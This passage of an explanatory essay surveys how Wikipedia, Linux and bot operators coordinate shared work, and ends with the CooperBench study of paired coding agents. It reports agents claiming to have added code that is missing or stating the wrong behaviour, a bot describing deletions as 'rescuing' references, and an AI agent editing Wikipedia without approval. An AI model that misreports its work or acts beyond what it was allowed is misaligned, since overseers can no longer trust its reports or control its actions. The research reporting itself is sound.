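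The pattern has exceptions. Warnings, the lightest penalty, went to people with low counts, perhaps because established editors know the rules and rarely need a warning. People who lost their administrator rights had high counts, but only administrators can receive that penalty. Grisel also acknowledges that the correlation could arise either because well-connected editors commit milder offences or because the committee spares them.

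The interviews support the second explanation. Editors who lost their cases complained about powerful cliques, but losers might do so in any court. The stronger evidence is that arbitrators themselves admitted giving long-time contributors more leeway. One former arbitrator said the committee finds it very hard to decide against an outcome that enough people push for. Grisel concludes that the committee mainly wants the fighting to stop, and that sanctioning one isolated person disturbs the community less than sanctioning ten with many friends. If so, arbitration can restore peace without being fair, though the data do not show how often it restores peace.

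Standing may matter even before a case begins. In *Conflict and Control*, Narayan, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected 1,483 proposed cases from 2004 to 2023. Their initial finding is that the committee's likelihood of accepting a case is associated with the filer's standing. This is again a correlation, and experienced editors may simply choose or present their cases better.

Knowing the procedures is itself an advantage. Long-standing editors know which noticeboard to use, how to turn a content disagreement into a complaint about conduct, and how to gather support without openly breaking the rule against recruiting allies. They can also outlast newcomers. Grisel quotes one editor who wrote that experienced opponents "will wear you out and exhaust you into submission". Hugo lost because he was persistent and alone. With a dozen friends and a better knowledge of the rules, he might have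 persuaded the committee that Greta was the problem.

### What the rules depend on

The three-revert rule works only if a project can tell who made each revert. Wikipedia applies the limit to each person, which fails when someone secretly runs several accounts. With AI agents, it isn't obvious whether to apply the limit to each agent or to each operator. If one operator gives 100 agents the same instruction, a limit of three per agent allows 300 reverts. A limit on reverts to the disputed passage might work better. For example, after three reverts by anyone, the passage could stay as it is until someone settles the dispute. The project wouldn't need to identify anyone, but a troublemaker could use up the limit on purpose.

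Semi-protection relies on it taking some effort to qualify a new account to edit. The ten-edit requirement may deter a bored teenager, but an agent can meet it in minutes, so only the four-day wait would slow the agent down.

"In use" notices and the bold, revert, discuss cycle depend on everyone reading the same discussion page. An agent that never opens the talk page will miss the reasons for a notice and the outcome of a discussion. Some Wikipedia editors reach people who skip the talk page by putting a hidden comment beside the disputed sentence, where the next person to edit it will see it. Programmers can do the same with comments in code.

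Protection, requests for comment and arbitration all need a judge whom the other editors accept. Wikipedia elects its administrators and arbitrators but still can't find enough people to close requests for comment. In a team of agents, the person or program that assigned the work can often be the judge. That settles whose decision counts, but the judge still needs time to read the dispute and enough knowledge to resolve it.

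Finally, sanctions deter only those they matter to, and a block may not matter to an agent. But removing its write access still protects the work, as long as its operator doesn't start another agent with the same instructions.

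## How does a work by thousands of volunteers stay coherent?

Stopping edit wars does not by itself make an article coherent. Kittur, Lee and Kraut point out in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence* that extra editors bring more resources to an article but also add to the work of coordinating. Whether the article benefits may therefore depend on how interdependent the editors' tasks are.

### Talking, or leaving most of the work to a few

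Kittur and Kraut found in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds in Wikipedia* (2008) that adding editors improved an article only when the editors coordinated in a suitable way, and otherwise did harm. According to Ren and colleagues, the study's sample contained 147,360 articles of all quality levels.

The study compared two kinds of coordination. Explicit coordination means discussion, which Kittur and Kraut measured by counting edits to the article's talk page. Implicit coordination means that a few editors set the direction by doing most of the work. Kittur and Kraut measured this with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is the average difference between two randomly drawn editors' edit counts, divided by twice the mean count. The coefficient is 0 if five editors make 20 edits each, and 0.6 if one makes 80 and the other four make 5 each.

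Kittur and Kraut measured each article's quality more than once and controlled for its earlier quality, since a good article has less room to improve. Discussion among editors and concentrating the work among a few of them both went with greater improvement, especially early in an article's life. But the benefit of discussion, unlike that of concentrating the work, declined as the number of editors grew.

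A likely reason is that discussion gets harder as the number of editors grows. Five editors form 10 pairs who might disagree, and 50 editors form 1,225. If one person has already written most of the article, the other 49 can see from the text where their additions belong. Most editors seem to work this way, since more than five times as many people edited the articles as posted on the talk pages.

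The measure of implicit coordination is weak because a high Gini coefficient shows only that a few people did most of the editing, not that they guided anyone else. An article might be good simply because one expert wrote nearly all of it. In a later study of 50 science and technology articles, Arazy and Nov found that concentrated editing was associated with more discussion, but not directly with higher quality. Ren and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the samples. The larger study is better evidence that concentrated editing is associated with quality, but neither study shows why.

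Ren and colleagues report that WikiProjects, groups of editors who look after many articles on one topic, got more editors to contribute when a small number of members organised the work.

### When discussion helps

*Life-cycle Changes in Modes of Coordination in Wikipedia Articles* (2018) follows six articles over time, two from each of three quality levels. All six first grew without discussion. The better articles then entered a second phase, in which more of the editing came from people who also talked to each other. After that, activity of both kinds fell. The two weakest articles never had a second phase. In one of them, "Business", the researchers linked 5,248 edits to an earlier edit of the same line, and the two editors had not talked first in any of these cases.

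Editors who talked to each other also edited differently. In the article on Abraham Lincoln, when two editors who had talked changed the same line, both edits were substantial about two thirds of the time, compared with 30% for editors who had not talked. The second figure was lower partly because so much of those editors' work was vandalism or its repair. Six articles are too few to show that discussion made the better ones good. Wikipedia also reviews articles before giving them its highest rating, and the review may produce discussion.

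Crowston and Rezgui, in *Effects of stigmergic and explicit coordination on Wikipedia article quality*, used a larger sample of 23 articles, with 296 yearly observations. They grouped each editor's work into sessions and noted whether each session involved the article, the talk page or both. They then used one year's edits to predict the article's quality at the start of the next year, as rated by a program on a five-point scale.

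| Type of edit | Average per article per year | Predicted gain from twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| Major, article only | 146 | 0.14 points |
| Minor, article only | 92 | 0.25 points |
| Major, session touching both pages | 39 | 0.08 points |
| Minor, session touching both pages | 10 | no clear effect |
| Talk page only | 30 | no clear effect |

For each additional edit, the predicted gain is more than twice as large when the editor also used the talk page. Crowston and Rezgui conclude that edits without discussion have the biggest effect, which is true of the totals, but doubling the major edits takes 146 more edits in the first row and only 39 in the third. The sample is small, and some editors may again have read the talk page without posting. Still, talk alone predicted nothing, so discussion seems to help only when the people who discuss a change also make it.

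### How Linux divides the work

One person can read a whole encyclopedia article, but nobody can keep track of every line of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and runs other programs. Its developers therefore divide the kernel into subsystems, such as networking and file storage, and give each one or more maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. A change moves up in stages:

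1. A developer who has fixed a fault in, say, a network driver emails the change to the maintainers responsible for that code and to a public mailing list.
2. Other developers review it, and the author revises it. A maintainer who is satisfied adds it to their own copy of the kernel.
3. That maintainer passes a batch of accepted changes to the maintainer of the wider subsystem.
4. Meanwhile, a test version called linux-next combines the subsystems' pending changes, so that clashes between them appear early.
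5. Every two or three months Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, spends about two weeks merging the batches from the subsystem maintainers. After that he mostly accepts only fixes until the next release.

Torvalds has the final say but looks closely at very little of the code. According to the kernel's guide to its development process, more than 9,500 changes went into version 2.6.38, and he chose only 112 of them directly. For the rest he relied on maintainers he trusted, many of whom relied on others in turn.

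The hierarchy works best when a change stays within one subsystem. When a change affects several, anyone who alters an internal kernel function must also fix all the kernel code that uses it. This rule cannot cover code that is still on someone else's branch, like B's report in the shop program, but a shared test version like linux-next exposes such a clash as soon as both changes reach it.

### Modular code and Conway's law

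A hierarchy like this is practical only if most changes stay local. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) measured this with "propagation cost", the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. In the shop program, the invoice and report files both call a function in the orders file. A change to the orders file can affect all three files, while a change to either of the others affects only that file. The propagation cost is therefore 5 of 9 possible effects, or 56%.

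The Mozilla web browser began as a product of the company Netscape. The first public version, released in 1998, had a propagation cost of about 17%, about three times that of a similar-sized version of Linux. Mozilla's developers then reorganised the code to make it more modular, and within the year its propagation cost fell below 3%, lower than that of Linux.

The programmer Melvin Conway proposed in 1968 that a system's design copies the communication structure of the organisation that builds it. One of his examples was a group of eight people who had to write two compilers, programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Five people worked on one compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the other, which ran in three.

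Later studies partly support Conway's law. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) compared open-source programs with commercial programs that did the same job. In every pair, the program from the more loosely connected organisation was more modular. This could mean that scattered volunteers write modular code because they rarely talk, or that only modular projects attract scattered volunteers, as Benkler's conditions for peer production suggest.

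Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) found that the way engineers are organised also predicts faults. They described each component of Windows Vista by facts such as how many engineers had worked on it, how many of those had left and how widely its contributors were spread across the company. Their model found 84% of the failure-prone components, and 86% of the components it flagged were failure-prone. For a model based on how much the code had changed, the figures were 80% and 79%. The study covers one product of one company, and difficult components may simply need more engineers.

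Conway's law fits open projects less well than firms. Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies and found that in firms the division of the work usually matched the division of the product, but in open collaborations people with no formal ties often worked on closely connected parts. A shared, visible codebase may make this possible, because contributors can read each other's work instead of asking about it. Agents can also read each other's work, but if Conway's law applies to them at all, the way a planning agent divides a task will also shape the code.

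### Standards that settle a question once

Wikipedia has no lead maintainer like Linux's Linus Torvalds and no chain of maintainers approving ordinary edits, and much of its consistency comes instead from standards that editors set once for all articles. The manual of style covers matters such as date formats and headings. Templates are reusable blocks that editors insert into pages, such as the box in an article on a bridge that lists its length and opening date. Changing a template changes every page that uses it, so the pages stay consistent, but any mistake in the template also appears on all of them.

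Under Wikipedia's core content policies, readers must be able to check an article's claims in reliable published sources. Editors may not add their own conclusions, and they must represent the significant published views fairly and in proportion. These policies turn many arguments about what is true into narrower arguments about sources. In the dispute over the bridge, Greta and Hugo each reasoned about what "opened" ought to mean. Following the policies, they would have checked what published histories say and, if good sources differed, could have given both dates.

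According to Ren and colleagues, policies save editors from renegotiating each case because they can cite an existing rule. Experienced editors who cited a policy were less likely to have their edits reverted, but citing one made no difference for new editors. Vague policies can also be misused. Kriplean and colleagues, whose work the review covers, found editors trying to control an article by imposing their own reading of the neutrality rule.

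Wikipedia did not start with this system. Aaltonen and Lanzara (2015), in *Building Governance Capability in Online Social Production*, trace how it grew between 2001 and 2009. They argue that the community gradually learned to govern itself, and that this ability lies in shared routines and does not depend on any particular person. They distinguish three periods:

- **Attracting contributors.** Six people contributed in January 2001, and there were still fewer than 3,000 active accounts a month at the end of 2003. The main problem was a lack of content. One of the oldest rules told people to ignore any rules that made them "nervous and depressed". Editors settled most problems article by article, by reverting and talking.
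- **Controlling growth.** The number of monthly contributors reached 191,138 in March 2007. Talk between individuals no longer contained the edit wars, so editors voted for the three-revert rule. They also built up a procedure for nominating articles, judging them against common criteria and promoting the best to "featured" status.
- **Protecting the result.** As growth levelled off, editors made rules about how to enforce other rules, including a procedure for approving bots and a way to hold back edits to some pages until someone had reviewed them.

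Editors wrote the rules on wiki pages, with the same tools they used for articles. So in principle, anyone who could edit an article could also help write the rules, and newcomers could read the results of past arguments.

Aaltonen and Lanzara selected their examples to fit a theory, so their history shows that rules often followed problems but not that the rules solved them. There is some separate evidence for the three-revert rule. Ren and colleagues cite a study that credits it with cutting reverts by half, though fewer reverts do not necessarily mean fewer disputes.

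### The price in concentrated power

The people who keep a project coherent also gain power over everyone else in it. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that this happens in all large democratic organisations. Under his "iron law of oligarchy", a small group of leaders takes control as an organisation grows, and their interests drift from the members' interests.

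Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the law on wikis hosted by the company Wikia, most of them about subjects such as games and television series. From 76,473 wikis they took roughly the 1% with the most contributors, which left 683 after they removed faulty data. For each week of each wiki's history, they estimated what went with having more contributors when other factors, such as the amount of editing, stayed the same. These are the estimates for a wiki with twice as many contributors:

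| Weekly measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Odds of appointing a new administrator | 14% lower |
| Administrators' edits to pages about running the wiki | about 2% higher |
| Administrators' reverts of experienced editors | about 3% higher |

All three changes are in the direction Michels predicted, but the last two are small. Shaw and Hill describe them as increases of 3% and 5% for every 1% increase in contributors, but the coefficients they report, 0.025 and 0.045, imply increases of only 0.025% and 0.045%. They acknowledge that for a typical wiki the effects amount to fractions of an edit per week, and that members might not notice them. The result on appointments is stronger. On a wiki about Seattle, for example, the number of contributors rose steadily until 2010, but nobody became an administrator after late 2005.

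It is also unclear whether these measures capture oligarchy. A revert shows that an administrator disagreed with an experienced editor, but not that the administrator acted out of self-interest. Kittur and Kraut would count a few people doing most of the work as coordination, while Shaw and Hill take similar behaviour as a sign of oligarchy. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the administrators' decisions improved the articles, which Shaw and Hill did not measure.

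Other researchers have found less oligarchy. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, traced the development of Wikipedia's verifiability policy and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. The study covered one policy on one unusually large wiki, so its finding is consistent with an average trend toward oligarchy across 683 others. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) examined projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software. It found that more of the formal rules applied to ordinary participants than to administrators, but that they were no more restrictive. However, written rules may differ from what administrators do in practice.

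Wikipedia editors without a title also lead others. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, summarised by Ren and colleagues, editors who were not administrators sent 60% of the messages that gave others instructions, feedback or encouragement. But non-administrators far outnumber administrators, and the average administrator sent over 32 times as many such messages as the average non-administrator.

Volunteers can also leave, and the free licence lets them copy the work and continue it elsewhere. In theory this restrains leaders, who could lose their contributors. But Shaw and Hill mention research suggesting that voluntary associations tend to be less democratic when members can easily leave. Unhappy members may go instead of staying to oppose the leaders, and copying an encyclopedia does not transfer its readers.

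The Croatian Wikipedia shows how badly concentrated power can turn out. Administrators who enforce one line can make articles agree with each other without making them true. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators controlled the site from at least 2011 to 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. They reverted the work of editors who objected and blocked their accounts. Between 2017 and 2020, the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp".

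The Serbian edition faced similar threats but largely escaped. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of both communities and propose that three conditions together made the takeover possible: the Croatian edition was a valuable target, it was slow to open positions of authority to others, and it preferred informal, personal leadership to formal procedures. A comparison of two editions cannot show how much each condition mattered. But the last two suggest that formal rules and regular appointments can protect a project, though both add to the bureaucracy volunteers often complain about.

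Volunteer editors pressed their complaints on Meta-Wiki, a site that serves all the language editions and that the Croatian administrators did not control. By 2020, largely because of volunteer editors' work, many of those administrators had lost their positions, and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders.

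## What happened when bots began editing Wikipedia?

Wikipedia's volunteers have had to govern bots, which are programs that edit automatically, as well as each other. Most bots follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. They have edited Wikipedia since 2002, which makes this the longest record of automated contributions to one shared work.

In October 2002, a bot called rambot used census tables to create about 30,000 articles on American cities in nine days, according to Wikipedia's history of Wikipedia bots. The English edition had about 50,000 articles at the time, according to the German website reframe Tech. An error in the data spoiled about 2,000 of the new articles, and so many new pages made it hard for editors to follow the list of recent changes. The editors responded by writing their first bot policy.

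Bots kept spreading on Wikipedia. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011), a chapter in *Critical Point of View*, reports that 17 of the 20 most active accounts on English Wikipedia were bots, and that they made about 16% of all edits. Many different people write and run them, so two bots can work on the same page without their operators knowing about each other.

### A study that found bots fighting

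In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) asked how often bots undo each other's edits. They used the edit histories of 13 Wikipedia language editions from 2001 to about 2010. To identify bots, they searched for account names containing some form of "bot" and added accounts with official bot status. They then checked that each account belonged to a human owner, which left 1,549 bots. They detected reverts by comparing hashes, and when a revert undid several edits, they treated the editor who made the first of them as the one reverted.

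| Group | Average reverts of others in the group | Reverts as a share of edits | Pairs in which both reverted the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots, English | 105 | 0.2% | 46% |
| Bots, German | 24 | 0.4% | 43% |
| Bots, Portuguese | 185 | 0.6% | 57% |
| Humans, English | 3 | 7.9% | 9% |

The high numbers in the first column mostly reflect how much bots edit. Portuguese bots reverted each other nearly eight times as often as German ones, but only about one and a half times as often per edit. The researchers warned that the high totals do not mean that bots fight more than people do.

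Tsvetkova and colleagues worried more about the pattern of reverts. When one human reverted another, the other usually did not revert back. Reverts between two bots more often went back and forth, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years. They concluded that even bots designed to help can end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because individuals create them without a formal way to coordinate with other owners. Most of these reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers expected the problem to have ended in 2013, when Wikipedia began keeping those links in a central database called Wikidata. Press coverage was less careful. Popular Science's *Wikipedia bots spent years fighting silent, tiny battles with each other* described bots with opposing tasks as reverting each other "ad infinitum" until a human noticed.

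The study tracked reverts between each pair of bots across all articles, not on one page. If one bot reverts another on the article about Estonia in March, and the second reverts the first on the article about Niels Bohr in April, the pair counts as having exchanged reverts, although neither bot has responded to the other.

### The same kind of revert, read in context

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the study with a new dataset in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years, and the reported scale of the fighting had surprised them. They collected every revert of one bot by another in seven language editions up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 in articles.

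Simple counts already suggested that most of these reverts were not fights. Half of them undid an edit that was at least 62 days old. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on the same page, and only 1.5% of the reverts belonged to an exchange of more than two reverts.

To find out what the bots were doing, Geiger and Halfaker then sorted the reverts by kind:

1. They picked individual reverts, including very fast and very slow ones, and looked up what had changed, what task each bot had permission to do, and what people had said about it.
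2. Once they understood a kind of revert, they wrote a search pattern for the comments that bots leave with such edits. English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative comments.
3. They inspected a random sample of the edits that each pattern had caught, and corrected the pattern if it caught the wrong ones.
4. They repeated this with whatever remained, until they had more than 60 patterns and few unexplained reverts.

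Maintaining links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts between bots in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated an upper limit on real conflict by adding the fights they had identified, the reverts they could not classify and those with "revert" in the comment. These came to 3.5%, so they set the limit at 4%. They then kept only cases where the same two bots had clashed more than once on a page and the revert had come within 180 days. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

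Reverts of other bots were at most 1% of the bots' edits to articles, so no more than about one bot edit in 2,500 was a revert in a real fight.

### One revert, step by step

The article on relations between Japan and the United States shows how upkeep can look like conflict. Editors have disagreed about the dash in its title, and the article has been at three addresses: "Japan-United States" with a hyphen, "Japan–United States" with a longer dash, and "Japan – United States" with spaces around the dash. When someone renames an article, the old title becomes a redirect, which sends readers to the new one. After a second rename, the oldest title points to a redirect instead of the article. Several bots find and repair these double redirects.

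| Date | Event | Article is now at | Hyphen page points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | An editor renames the article | Long dash | Long dash |
| 15 February 2009 | A second editor renames it | Spaced dash | Long dash (a double redirect) |
| Within five hours | Xqbot repairs the redirect | Spaced dash | Spaced dash |
| 15 September 2009 | A third editor renames it back | Long dash | Spaced dash (a double redirect) |
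| Soon afterwards | DarknessBot repairs the redirect | Long dash | Long dash |

After the last step, the hyphen page has exactly the text it had in July 2008. The hashes of the two versions match, so a program records that DarknessBot reverted Xqbot. Repairing the article's other old titles produced 24 more such reverts within minutes.

But the two bots had the same task and ran the same code, so swapping them would not have changed the result. It isn't even clear that the people were fighting, since the second and third editors both cited the style guide, whose advice on dashes had apparently changed between their edits. In the earlier example of the shop's program, contributor A renamed a function and nobody updated the monthly report. These bots do that kind of updating for Wikipedia's links.

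Similarly, in the largest case, in March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. It was deleting lists of links that Wikidata had made redundant, and its operator had first got permission from many of the language editions.

### The fights that were real

Geiger and Halfaker also found bots that did work against each other. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the title. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened links like these, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts in total, although the developers had no real disagreement. It stopped when someone raised the problem on a talk page and the developer changed the program.

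A bug caused a faster conflict in July 2016. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but it deleted parts of the references instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored the missing parts, and Cyberbot II deleted them again. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one page.

In a third case, the bots had conflicting instructions. Editors decided in August 2009 to rename a category of video games, and an administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new name. The administrator forgot to remove an old redirect. RussBot read it as an instruction to use the old name and moved all the articles back, and Cydebot then moved them to the new name again. RussBot's developer noticed and removed the redirect. Nothing was wrong with either program. A team of agents could easily have the same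 conflict if a planner changes a decision and tells only some of the workers.

### What a log of reverts leaves out

Tsvetkova and colleagues were right that well-meant bots can undo each other's work for years, as Mathbot and FrescoBot did. Their study also drew attention to a lot of avoidable work. Each language edition stored its own copy of the links to all the others, so when an article was renamed, bots had to edit many copies. Wikidata replaced the copies with one central record, and reverts between bots fell after 2013. Storing a shared fact in one place may likewise help a team of agents more than better rules for updating copies.

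Geiger and Halfaker have much better evidence on how common conflict was, because they looked at what the edits did. Their percentages still need some care. The move to Wikidata added many harmless reverts to their total, so the share of real fights may have been higher in the decade that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. Geiger and Halfaker also counted only full reverts, and could read discussions in English more easily than those in other languages. They report that every real conflict they examined had already been resolved by Wikipedians, but they may have missed conflicts that nobody had noticed, since those are harder to recognise than ones people have discussed.

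A revert shows only that a page has returned to an earlier state. To tell whether two bots are in conflict, we need to know the purpose of each bot's edit and what changed between the edits. It helps to check whether the first bot would make the same edit again. Mathbot did so the next day, but Xqbot would not, because its edit was correct only while the article had the spaced title.

So anyone who monitors a team of agents by counting reverts could mistake routine maintenance for a problem. The count is much more informative if each agent records its task and its reason with every change. Someone still has to compare the stated reason with the change itself. Cyberbot II, for example, described its edits as "rescuing" references in its edit comments while it was deleting parts of them.

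### How Wikipedia governs its bots

Anyone who wants to run a bot on English Wikipedia applies to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers that has existed since 2004. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the application must name a specific task that other editors agree is worth doing. Permission covers only that task. For example, an operator whose bot removes deleted categories from articles must apply again before it removes deleted files. Without this rule, a harmless bot could gradually take on tasks that nobody had agreed to. Geiger and Halfaker mention an operator on German Wikipedia who set off a dispute by going beyond the approved task.

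The group usually asks for a trial run next, so that people can catch mistakes while there are few to repair. On Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (2008), one editor complained of finding one morning that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Another replied that trials typically stop at 50 or 100 edits. After the trial, a bot by convention makes at most 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit permission to go faster. All but the most urgent tasks should run slowly enough for people to review the edits.

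A bot must have its own account, and the account's page must name the operator. This lets other editors see which changes are automatic and whom to ask about them. Administrators can also block the bot without blocking its operator. Most bot accounts have a flag that hides their edits from the standard list of recent changes. The flag prevents the kind of flooding that rambot caused, but as a result fewer people check what bots do.

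A bot's operator has to answer complaints and repair any damage, so that other volunteers don't have to. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or exceeds its permission. When several editors complained about Cyberbot II, its developer switched it off, fixed the bug and explained what had gone wrong.

The policy also bars bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, unless a person supervises them or the operator meets strict conditions. The worry is that nobody can foresee every case in which an apparent mistake is correct. On the same talk page, an editor objected to a bot called Yobot, which was replacing the codes for Greek letters with the letters themselves. A Greek capital alpha looks just like a Roman A, so later editors might not know which it was.

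### A bot that followed the rules and still caused a dispute

Wikipedia's guidelines ask people to sign their comments on talk pages, and volunteers had long added missing signatures by hand. In December 2006, an editor called Hagerman started a bot, HagermanBot, to add them automatically. One member of the Bot Approvals Group had approved it within two days of the application, and nobody else had joined the discussion. The bot signed 790 comments on its first day.

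Geiger describes the complaints that soon followed. One editor always signed by typing a name, which the bot did not recognise as a signature, so it added another. Other people objected on principle. The guideline had not changed, but it had been more or less optional when people corrected a few comments, sometimes days later. The bot made it compulsory by correcting every comment immediately.

Hagerman eventually let people opt out. Other operators adopted the idea, and editors created a "nobots" tag that anyone can put on a page to ask bots to leave it alone. The tag works only on bots programmed to look for it, but the approvals group began to require such a feature from many new bots.

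### How well the approvals work

Bots rarely get into real fights, which suggests that the system works reasonably well. This is weak evidence for any particular rule, because there is no similar encyclopedia without the rules to compare with Wikipedia. Most bots also do narrow, repetitive jobs, which might rarely conflict under any system.

In *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*, Dalgali and Crowston examined 100 applications to see what the group considers. Discussions lasted about 21 days on average for the bots it approved and 12 for those it refused. Words about usefulness and trial results were common in the approved cases, but words about harm were not among the most frequent, although the policy requires bots to be harmless. Reviewers may still consider harm, since they can look for damage in a trial without using the word. But HagermanBot shows that a quick technical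 review can miss how people will react.

The group sometimes prevents bots from interfering with each other. In 2018 it refused a new bot for repairing double redirects, partly because existing bots already did this and waited before editing very recent redirects, which someone might still be working on. So Tsvetkova and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that bot owners had no formal mechanism for coordination. But a trial mainly tests one bot at a time. A trial of 50 or 100 edits would probably have missed the clash between Mathbot and FrescoBot, because FrescoBot returned so rarely.

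Approval also depends on operators asking for it. In 2006, someone ran PocKleanBot without permission until the community banned it. The bot left people unrequested messages about articles that needed work. Gizmodo reported that in March 2026, Wikipedia blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist as an unapproved bot after it had been editing for weeks, according to the agent itself. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit without prior approval, but a company that runs its own agents can prevent unapproved edits by giving each agent write access only after it has passed a trial.

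## How do AI agents fail when they share an artifact?

Testing agents one at a time cannot show how well they work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in pairs and found that two agents sharing a job did much worse than one agent doing all of it.

### Two agents with one feature each

CooperBench has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same library. Each feature changes about 50 lines on average. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features, so they knew the features could coexist. But the features overlap by design, and the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted in 77% of the tasks.

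1. Each agent gets a description of its own feature and a private copy of the code. It cannot see its partner's copy.
2. The agents work at the same time, with up to 100 actions each. They can send messages, which appear automatically at the recipient's next step.
3. Software merges the two sets of changes. If they conflict, it tries keeping both sides' lines, and then a small language model trained to repair trivial conflicts.
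4. The merged code must pass the tests for both features.

For comparison, a single agent built both features alone. The models date from late 2025.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
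| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |
| All five | 1,039 (32%) | 558 (17%) | 46% |

The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 30%, while its main text gives around 50% for the leading models. The 50% figure is roughly right, though a little high for GPT-5 and Claude. The 30% figure is hard to explain, because no obvious average of these counts produces it. Even weighting every difficulty level equally yields 41%. In the abstract for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues changed the wording to "at least 30%", which is correct but loose. A loss of somewhat under half is a better summary.

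Splitting the work does not have to lower the success rate this much. According to the same revised abstract, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under constraints where agents solved three out of ten. Weak coding doesn't fully explain the agents' failures, because pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

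In a small trial on 46 tasks, success fell further as agents were added, from 69% with two to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is likely if each extra agent brings another feature that has to work. But if every feature succeeded independently at the rate the two-agent result implies (about 83%), four agents would still succeed 47% of the time, so the drop to 30% suggests that adding agents also hurts in some other way.

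### Why messages did not help

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but messaging made no significant difference to how many tasks they solved. Pairs of GPT-5 agents solved 27.9% of tasks both with and without it.

Messages between agents prevented merge conflicts. With an ordinary merge and no repairs, GPT-5 pairs solved 20.4% of tasks if they could talk and 13.9% if they couldn't. But automatic repairs recovered more of the work of pairs that couldn't talk, and the advantage disappeared. For GPT-5, at least, the messages mostly prevented conflicts that software could fix.

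The software could not fix disagreement about what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues describe a task in which two agents had to extend a function that groups items, such as users by city. One had to add an option for whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly made the function ignore capitalization by default. The second reported the opposite default in a status message, neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

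The researchers conclude that agents are much better at agreeing on where to edit ("spatial" coordination) than on what to build ("semantic" coordination). The researchers' instructions probably contributed to this difference. They told the agents to prevent all merge conflicts and to negotiate exact line ranges, but put far less emphasis on agreeing how the features should behave.

To find the underlying causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs and sorted them into three types:

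| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations: an agent has heard its partner's plan but works as if the plan did not exist | 42% | An agent announces that it will call its partner's new function, then writes code as if the function won't be there |
| Broken commitments: an agent does not do what it promised | 32% | An agent promises to add a check at certain lines and reports it done, but the merged code has no such check |
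| Poor communication: the agents never exchange the information they need | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

*AECP* (2026), a proposal for a communication protocol for coding agents, notes that in both of the first two types, the information reached the agents but their next actions were inconsistent with it. These types make up about three quarters of the sample, so clearer messages alone would not prevent most of the failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which an agent warned that the branches would conflict if its partner also added a certain piece of code. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. Its copy of that part contained a mistake, which ended up in the merged code.

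Fifty runs are a small sample, and other readers might classify the failures differently. The private copies also made some failures more likely. An agent that can't see its partner's branch, for example, can't verify the partner's claim to have added a check.

### How far the gap has closed

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026), the project's own report site, published results for a newer model, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex:

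| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) |
| Two equal agents that can fetch each other's code | 329 of 645 (51%) |
| A lead agent and a member, with shared notes and a task list | 390 of 636 (61%) |

Two equal agents now did only about 8% worse than one, whereas two GPT-5 agents had done 42% worse. The model was better, the agents used a different tool, and they could see each other's code, so it isn't clear how much each change helped. Seeing each other's code also caused a new problem. In 32% of the pairs, both agents submitted identical changes, and the project's report describes how agents that kept copying from each other could end up with only one of the two features.

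The pair with a lead agent did better than a single agent, apparently because the lead combined the two features and tested the result before submitting it. This advantage may not be reliable, since a later CooperBench analysis of 50 pairs found an advantage of only two percentage points, which is within the noise.

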